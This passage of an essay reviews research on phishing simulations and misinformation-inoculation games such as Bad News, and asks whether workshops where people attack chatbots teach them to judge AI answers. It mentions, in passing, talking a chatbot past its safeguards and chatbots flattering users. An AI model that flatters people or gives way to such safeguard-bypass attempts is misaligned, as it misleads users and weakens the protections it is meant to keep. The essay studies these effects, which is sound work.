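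The interval includes quite large benefits as well as none, so Prümmer and colleagues go too far in concluding that the result shows "a clear inability of current training approaches to change behaviour". The gap between the two averages is more useful, and the AI studies found a similar gap between attitudes and behaviour. According to Leiden Security and Global Affairs' *The way forward for cybersecurity training programs*, the researchers last searched for studies in August 2023, so the meta-analysis doesn't include the Californian experiment or the more recent ones from Switzerland and the United States.

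A reminder just before an attack might do more than a course months earlier. Yeng (2026), in *Cognitive Dissonance–Based Priming Intervention*, tested such a reminder at a Norwegian hospital by adding to a staff survey a message about the conflict between knowing the risks of phishing and clicking anyway. Of the 32 people who had read the message, 14 (44%) clicked on a fake phishing email sent afterwards, compared with 22 of the 34 (65%) who had answered the survey without the message. With so few people, the difference wasn't statistically significant. Among the 753 employees who hadn't answered the survey, 53% clicked.

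### How fast the effect fades

In the 2009 trial, the benefit was still there after four weeks. However, Ho and colleagues describe several studies in which people did better on security tests right after a course but were back at their old level four or five months later, and another in which the improvement was gone after one month. Luo's *Phish me once, shame on you; phish me twice, shame on me* summarises earlier research as showing that employees typically forget anti-phishing training after one to six months.

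Fading might also explain some of the disagreement between the field experiments:

| Experiment | Time between fake emails | What the figures count | No lesson | Lesson |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blair and colleagues | 2 to 7 days | People who clicked on day 28 | 44.2% | 24.5% |
| Lain and colleagues, 2024 | At least two weeks | People who fell for all three, among those who fell for any | 7.9% | 0.7% |
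| Ho and colleagues | About a month | Clicks, averaged over ten emails | 13.76% | 12.04% |
| Lain and colleagues, 2021 | About two months | Fake emails that led to a dangerous action | 3.7% | 4.6% |
| Rozema and Davis | One email, up to three months after training | People who clicked | 9.8% | 10.5% |

The lessons helped most where fake emails came often and didn't help where they were months apart. We would expect this if each failure made people careful for only a few weeks. The experiments differ in many other ways, including what they counted, so the pattern is only suggestive. Forgetting also can't explain why the lesson did harm in the 2021 experiment, since people who forget a lesson should be as careful as they were before it.

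If a single afternoon of breaking chatbots works like phishing training, its effect on behaviour might last weeks, and a test at the end of the afternoon would measure that effect at its strongest. Even the French pupils' later test fell well within the period when phishing training seems to work.

### People who click once tend to click again

The university employees in Hydari and colleagues' study clicked on 20% of fake emails if they had clicked on the previous one and on 9% if they hadn't. Everyone who clicked saw a lesson, but this gap makes the lesson look worse than it was, because some people are more likely to click due to their job or how they handle email. After adjusting for such lasting differences and for people's earlier behaviour, the researchers estimated that clicking on one email raised the chance of clicking on the next by between 1.4 and 7.1 percentage points.

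Even the lower estimate is an increase in clicking. However, no group clicked without seeing a lesson, so people might have clicked even more often without the lessons.

The tendency to click again was stronger when the next email used similar means of persuasion, such as urgency or authority. The university employees seem to have had weaknesses for particular kinds of appeal that one lesson didn't remove. This is surprising, because we might expect a lesson to help most against a near copy of the email that prompted it. The Berlin students, by contrast, got better at catching the kind of failure they had met.

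The tendency largely disappeared after lessons that explained how scammers play on emotions and mental shortcuts, or that urged people to report suspicious emails. It became slightly stronger after lessons that marked the suspicious details in the email. Different lessons came with different emails, and there were only 17 of each, so other features of those emails could explain the difference. But if the result holds up, teaching people how they get fooled works better than teaching them what a particular fake looks like. For chatbots, that would mean spending more time on why a fluent answer feels true and less on collections of funny mistakes.

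### What click rates leave out

Defenders of simulations object that clicks are the wrong thing to count, because an organisation needs only one employee to recognise an attack and report it quickly. The IT department can then warn the others or delete the email.

The 2021 Swiss experiment supports the first part of this. The company had added a button for reporting suspicious emails, and employees kept using it throughout the 15 months. About 10% of the reports of the fake emails arrived within five minutes, and 30 to 40% within half an hour. Lain and colleagues estimate that if an attacker sent an email to 100 people in a company of 1,000, between 8 and 25 would report it, one of them probably within five minutes. In the last five months, employees' reports would have exposed 252 real phishing campaigns.

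False alarms also take little work to handle. About half of the real emails that people reported were harmless, but software sorted out most of them, and the IT department had to look at only one or two a day. An employee who is unsure about an email can report it instead of having to either trust it or ignore it.

Embedded lessons still may not be worth having, because people might report just as much without them. In the American company, 9.7% of trained employees reported the fake email, compared with 8.9% of the control group, and the difference wasn't significant. Ho and colleagues didn't study reporting. Replying to employees' reports may encourage them to report more. In the Swiss company, employees who were told that they had correctly reported a malicious email went on to report more than the comparison group. This somewhat overstates the effect of the replies, because only people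 who had spotted at least one malicious email could receive one, while the comparison group included people who had reported only harmless emails.

Chatbot users have no good equivalent. Each user gets a separate answer, so when one person notices an invented reference, nobody can remove it from everyone else's essay. The closest equivalent is a group working on the same question, like the girls who began to check ChatGPT's multiplication after they saw others doing it.

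### How far phishing resembles breaking a chatbot

Phishing training has the easier task in the most important respect, because employees fail in their own inbox and later face the same decision there. Someone who breaks a chatbot has to apply a lesson about safeguard failures to factual errors. If people who have just been fooled by an email are only slightly less likely to fall for another, we should expect a smaller improvement from people who break chatbots.

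Employees are also victims, whereas someone who breaks a model is the attacker. (In some games people write the phishing emails themselves, but that is a different kind of training.) I think this counts against breaking models too, because the employee learns that she can be fooled, while the attacker learns that the model can be fooled and may come away feeling cleverer than it. On the other hand, an attacker has to think about how the system works, while an employee can click and close the page without thinking.

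The clearest advantage of breaking a model is that it holds people's attention. Everyone at a workshop takes part, not only those who fail a test, and people enjoy it enough to stay. Most of the Koreans who attacked chatbots wanted more time, while the typical employee spent less than ten seconds on the phishing lesson. The results from the 2009 volunteers suggest that lessons work much better on people who are interested. But attention isn't enough by itself, since the compulsory exercises at the American company added nothing to the effect of the videos. Openly inviting people to trick a machine also avoids the resentment that employees may feel when their employer tricks them.

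Real phishing emails are rare, so even slightly more caution can make employees miss many honest emails for each attack they avoid. Suppose an employee receives one phishing email for every 1,000 honest ones, and training lowers her chance of clicking on it by 1.7 percentage points. The training then prevents one click for every 59 phishing emails, which arrive alongside 59,000 honest ones. If it also makes her ignore an additional 1% of the honest emails, she misses 590 of them for each attack she avoids. That might still be worthwhile if the attack would have shut down a hospital.

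Chatbots are wrong on many questions more often than emails are phishing attempts, so suspicion of chatbots does less harm. This supports having people break models, though less strongly as chatbots improve.

An employer can send staff a fake phishing email every month for years and tell them each time whether they fell for it, but a workshop on breaking AI models happens once, and afterwards nobody points out the chatbot's wrong answers. The closest counterpart to a phishing simulation is therefore a reliance drill rather than an attack on a model. In a reliance drill, an employer plants wrong answers in the AI tools its staff use and tells anyone who accepts one that it was wrong. The phishing experiments suggest running the drill every few weeks, keeping the explanation short, and comparing the results with those of people who are never told they were wrong.

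## Games in which the player is the manipulator

In some training games, the player manipulates others, for instance by spreading false news to win followers. These games have more in common with attacks on AI models than phishing simulations, which trick employees, because the player takes the attacker's side. Researchers have tested them on tens of thousands of people, sometimes against a control group.

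### A weakened dose of manipulation

Most of the games draw on inoculation theory, which the psychologist William McGuire developed in the 1960s. A vaccine uses a weakened virus to prompt the body to produce antibodies. McGuire thought that hearing a weak attack on a belief, together with a rebuttal, could similarly prepare people for stronger attacks. They notice that their belief is vulnerable, which motivates them to defend it, and they learn how to answer the attack. McGuire also suspected that people would benefit more from working out the rebuttals themselves than from reading them.

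Aleksey Komissarov, who teaches courses on working with AI, applies the theory to chatbots in *From Diagnosis to Inoculation*. He argues that falling for an invented fact protects a student more than hearing about invented facts does. In one of his examples, a chatbot praised a student's statistical method and missed a basic flaw that a classmate spotted immediately. From then on, the student asked the chatbot what was wrong with an approach before asking whether it was good.

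Komissarov calls his proposal "theoretically grounded but empirically untested in the AI domain". He also points out that a chatbot flatters its user because it has learned to produce answers that people approve of, not because it is trying to manipulate her, as a propagandist would. McGuire wanted to protect beliefs that people already held, whereas chatbot users need to learn a new skill, deciding when to trust an answer. Komissarov suspects that this takes longer to learn than a short game allows. He wants a trial to compare lessons based on experience with lessons that only explain, and to check whether resistance to one kind of AI distortion carries over to others.

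### Playing a propagandist

The best-known inoculation game is Bad News, which takes about 15 minutes. The player starts as an anonymous social media user and builds a fake news empire by choosing what to post. She gains followers when she posts what a real propagandist would. She loses credibility if she lies too blatantly, and loses the game if her credibility drops to zero. She earns badges for six techniques: impersonating others, stirring up emotions, polarising groups, inventing conspiracies, discrediting critics and trolling.

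*Fake news game confers psychological resistance against online misinformation* (Roozenbeek and van der Linden, 2019) reports the first large test. Players rated the reliability of the same tweets from 1 to 7 before and after the game. Three tweets were false, including one in which a fake HBO account announced that a salary dispute would delay the next season of *Game of Thrones*. Two others were true, and said that President Trump wanted to build a wall on the Mexican border and that Brexit would happen in 2019. The researchers included the true tweets to see whether players simply became more sceptical of everything.

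About 14,000 people completed both sets of ratings. Their ratings of the false tweets fell by at least 0.30 standard deviations, and their ratings of the true ones fell by at most 0.04. The players seemed to get better at telling false tweets from true ones, but there was no control group, and the players were volunteers who had mostly heard of the game through the news.

Nobody in this study received material to view passively, so it can't show that producing misinformation builds more resistance than passively seeing it, though Komissarov cites it as evidence for that claim.

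Basol, Roozenbeek and van der Linden (2020), in *Good News about Bad News*, added a control group. They randomly assigned 198 people to play Bad News or Tetris, and had them rate 18 false tweets and 3 true ones before and after playing. Belief in the false tweets fell 0.60 standard deviations more among Bad News players than among Tetris players. The researchers concluded that the game helped people spot misinformation, but they left the true tweets out of their analysis.

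### Better judgement or more doubt?

People can come to believe much less false news without getting better at telling it from true news. Suppose a player accepts 96% of true stories and 42% of false ones before a game, and 90% and 24% afterwards. Her discrimination (d′), calculated as for AI advice, is about 2 both times, although she seems to have improved because her acceptance fell by 18 points for false stories and only 6 for true ones. Only her response bias has changed, with c rising from about −0.8 to −0.3.

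After a game, a player may demand more evidence before she believes any story. Most true stories easily meet this higher standard, but many false ones had only just met the lower one, so she stops believing them. A larger fall in belief for false stories than for true ones therefore doesn't prove that a game has improved anyone's judgement.

*Gamified Inoculation Interventions Do Not Improve Discrimination Between True and Fake News* (Modirrousta-Galian and Higham, 2023) used signal detection theory to separate the two effects in five earlier papers. Four tested Bad News, and the fifth tested Go Viral!, a five-minute game about Covid-19 misinformation that plays much like Bad News.

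Players in these studies had given ratings, not yes-or-no answers. The researchers therefore treated each point on the rating scale as a possible cut-off for believing an item. At each cut-off, they calculated H, the share of true items rated at least that high, and F, the same share for false items. Plotting H against F gives what is known as a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. Two measures follow from these shares:

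- The area under the curve measures discrimination. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen true item gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen false one, counting ties as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect judgement gives 1.
- B″D = [(1 − H)(1 − F) − HF] / [(1 − H)(1 − F) + HF] measures response bias. It runs from −1 for someone who calls everything true to +1 for someone who calls everything false.

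The table shows how much each measure rose, in standard deviations. The averages cover eight groups that played one of the two games and five control groups.

| | Discrimination, game | Discrimination, control | Bias towards "false", game | Bias towards "false", control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roozenbeek and van der Linden | 0.17 | – | 0.40 | – |
| Basol and colleagues | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.47 | 0.12 |
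| Go Viral! against Tetris | 0.59 | 0.46 | 0.84 | 0.19 |
| Average of all groups | 0.17 | 0.09 | 0.57 | 0.16 |

On average, the games made people more likely to call news false, significantly more so than Tetris or no game did (p = .012). They didn't improve people's ability to tell true news from false significantly more than the control conditions did (p = .606). In the study of Go Viral!, even Tetris players seemed to get much better at telling true Covid-19 news from false, probably because the last test used easier items. Without the control group, the researchers could have credited Go Viral! with all of its players' improvement.

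A modest benefit is still possible. The difference in discrimination between the games and the control conditions was 0.08, with a 95% confidence interval of about −0.2 to 0.4, calculated from the published figures.

Bad News did slightly improve discrimination in the 2019 study, which Modirrousta-Galian and Higham attribute to the choice of tweets. Before the game, players rated the true tweets 6.1 out of 7 on average, since the wall and Brexit had been widely reported. General distrust would hardly have lowered those ratings. It could more easily lower the ratings of the false tweets, which started at 2.6, because few players can have known for certain whether Game of Thrones was delayed.

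*Mixed News about the Bad News Game* (Graham, Skov and colleagues, 2023) reports an independent replication that used more true tweets, and less obvious ones. Four teams of psychology students in Canada ran versions of the 2020 experiment with 353 people, who each rated 24 false tweets and 8 true ones. Among Bad News players, belief in the false tweets fell by 0.58 standard deviations and belief in the true ones by 0.51. Neither fell significantly among Tetris players. Bad News players' ability to tell true tweets from false ones didn't change, and the data favoured no effect over an effect by about eight to one.

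If the students had looked only at the false tweets, they would have reported four successful replications. The game lowered belief in false tweets significantly more than belief in true ones in one team's data (p = .04), but not in the other three teams' data or in the combined data.

### The game designers' reply

Van der Linden and others replied with a larger analysis of the same kind. In *A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation*, Simchon, Zipori and colleagues (2025) combined 33 experiments involving 37,025 participants. They found that both games and videos improved discrimination without making people more sceptical overall.

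The new analysis of 33 experiments has much more data than Modirrousta-Galian and Higham had. But Stafford notes in his newsletter essay *Helping people spot misinformation* that all 33 come from the same extended research group. If their false headlines shared unrealistic signs of being false, players could learn to spot those signs without getting better at judging real news, and adding similar experiments wouldn't fix the problem. Stafford also cites independent data from Hoes and colleagues (2024), which showed more scepticism but no improvement in telling true news from false. Still, the new analysis made him more inclined to think that inoculation works.

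Some of the disagreement comes from how researchers calculate discrimination, the ability to tell manipulative content from other content. *Technique-based inoculation against real-world misinformation* (2022) reports two experiments in which Bad News players' discrimination improved significantly, judging by their average ratings. But Seabrooke, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham, in *Re-Examining the Bad News Game*, list results from ROC curves for the same data. In the first experiment, with 1,216 players, discrimination improved by a negligible 0.02 standard deviations, while bias towards "false" judgments rose by 0.37.

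The game's own researchers have also reported unfavourable results. *The Misinformation Susceptibility Test (MIST)* describes a validated set of true and false headlines, which the researchers gave to Bad News players. They expected players to become better at telling true headlines from false ones and less distrustful in general. Seabrooke and colleagues cite the outcome as another case where the game made people more sceptical but no better at telling the two apart.

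The largest improvement in discrimination in any Bad News trial, 0.45 standard deviations, came from 1,002 people in India. They all saw the same set of headlines before the game and a different set after it, so the second set may just have been easier. Seabrooke and colleagues repeated the test with 150 Indian participants, half of whom saw the sets in the opposite order. Discrimination, measured by the average area under the curve, was 0.73 before the game and 0.72 after it. Response bias didn't change significantly either, so the game doesn't always make people more sceptical.

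This trial had no control group, used only two true headlines per test, and had too few participants to detect a slight improvement. The evidence as a whole is compatible with a small average gain in discrimination, but a large one seems unlikely because independent researchers keep failing to find it.

Seabrooke and colleagues suggest several reasons why Bad News might not improve judgement. Players spend the game on false news and learn little about recognising true news. The techniques aren't unique to false news either. Reputable newspapers also publish polarising stories, so a player who learns to distrust polarising language will distrust some honest reporting.

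Giving people feedback might help. Leder and colleagues published an experiment in 2024 with 2,558 people, some of whom played Bad News and then did exercises that told them whether their judgements were right. Their discrimination rose by 0.06 standard deviations, while people who only played the game showed no significant change. The shift towards "false" was also smaller with the exercises (0.16, against 0.35 without them). The improvement in discrimination was tiny, but the exercises may have prevented some of the general distrust. That would fit the experiments with the assistant that was always wrong, where people's reliance depended on whether they learned the correct answers.

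### Playing, reading and forgetting

If McGuire was right about active practice, games should work better than reading material on the same subject. The second Go Viral! study tested this by giving a third group infographics about Covid-19 misinformation. Players and readers both became more suspicious of false news than the Tetris group, but players also became more suspicious of true news. A week later, only the players were still more suspicious of false news, and they were no longer more suspicious of true news.

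Later experiments gave less encouraging results on how long a game's effect lasts. Maertens, Roozenbeek and colleagues (2025), in *Psychological booster shots targeting memory increase long-term resistance against misinformation*, tested different people at each of three times. Immediately after playing Bad News, players rated misleading posts as much less reliable than the control group did (d = 0.78). The effect was no longer significant after 9 days (d = 0.24) or after 29 days. Participants rated only misleading posts, so it is unclear whether the players had lost better judgement or mostly general doubt, which would be no great loss.

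A text about climate change worked about as well as Bad News at first (0.74), and its effect was still significant after 29 days (0.28). This doesn't prove that reading is better than playing, because the text warned people about the specific claim they would later see, that scientists disagree about global warming, whereas Bad News taught six general techniques. Maertens and colleagues think specific material may be easier to remember and to connect with a later attack. For the same reason, the effect of an exercise about one fault of chatbots might last longer than that of a general lesson that AI can be tricked, but the exercise would cover fewer errors.

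The researchers also tried to refresh what people had learned. Those who played a new version of Bad News after about ten days remembered the techniques better a month after the first game, but they weren't significantly more resistant to misleading posts. Reminders worked better for people who had first watched a short video about emotional language. A second video that explained the technique again preserved the whole effect for a month, whereas one that only repeated the warning helped little more than no reminder. In the Swiss phishing experiment, a reminder that taught nothing worked about as well as a lesson, though that reminder came with a threat of compulsory training.

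Repeated testing can act as a reminder. In one earlier experiment, researchers tested Bad News players again after 1, 5 and 13 weeks, and the players remained more sceptical at the end. In another, players took no test between the first day and the ninth week, and the effect had gone by then. Researchers who repeatedly test workshop participants may therefore make the benefits last longer than they would in ordinary life.

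### Writing phishing messages

Writing a phishing email is a more direct way to practise deception, but no published trial seems to have tested whether it makes people better at recognising such emails. *A review of organization-oriented phishing research* mentions training that helps cybersecurity students create spear-phishing attacks, which are messages tailored to a particular victim. That training aims to help students write effective attacks rather than read messages more carefully.

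*Creative Persuasion* came close to testing the idea. In the first phase, participants played attackers who wrote several phishing emails and tried to get them past detection. In the second, other participants played ordinary users and judged these emails mixed with honest ones. The aim was to find which strategies made attacks succeed. If the attackers had also judged a set of emails, alongside people who had never written one, the study could have shown whether writing attacks helps people recognize them.

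Most phishing games have the player defend against attacks instead of launching them. *Alexa, What's a Phishing Email?* describes a role-playing game that simulates attacks so that the player can practise resisting them. In *Phishing Awareness via Game-Based Learning* (2025), players complete missions involving fake emails and text messages. The researchers randomly assigned 28 people to play the game or to a control group, and players' confidence in detecting phishing rose by 30%. The sample was small, and there is no evidence that the players detected more phishing, so they may only have become overconfident.

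### How far this supports attacking AI models

Bad News players practise the tricks that somebody may later use on them. By contrast, someone who talks a chatbot into revealing a password may never see a plausible wrong answer during the exercise or practise refuting one. In that case, the exercise lacks both the weakened example of misinformation and the rebuttal that inoculation theory calls for. Cracking Aegis players were tested on something closer to what they had practised, since they used deception in the game and then received a deceptive email, but most of them still clicked on the link.

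Bad News players choose between ready-made posts, while someone attacking a chatbot has to write her own prompts and change them when they fail. McGuire would probably have expected this extra effort to strengthen whatever the attacker learns, but the problem is that she learns how to get round a safeguard.

The propaganda that Bad News covers often has visible signs, such as emotional language or a misspelled account name, but a chatbot's wrong answers usually don't. Even a game about wrong answers that taught players to be wary of confident ones would therefore make them doubt right and wrong answers about equally. To tell the two apart, players would have to learn, for example, how to check a reference or which subjects the model gets wrong.

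Flattery is a better candidate for inoculation. A player could tell a chatbot that she thinks her essay is excellent and watch it agree, then call the same essay weak in a new conversation and see whether it agrees again. Komissarov proposes a similar game, in which learners deliberately create flattering and misleading conversations. The player would practise getting a chatbot to flatter her, which she might otherwise do by accident.

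Nobody has tested such a game. In the survival exercise, learning to prompt against flattery didn't improve people's final answers. Players of a flattery game might likewise learn to recognise flattery without making better decisions.
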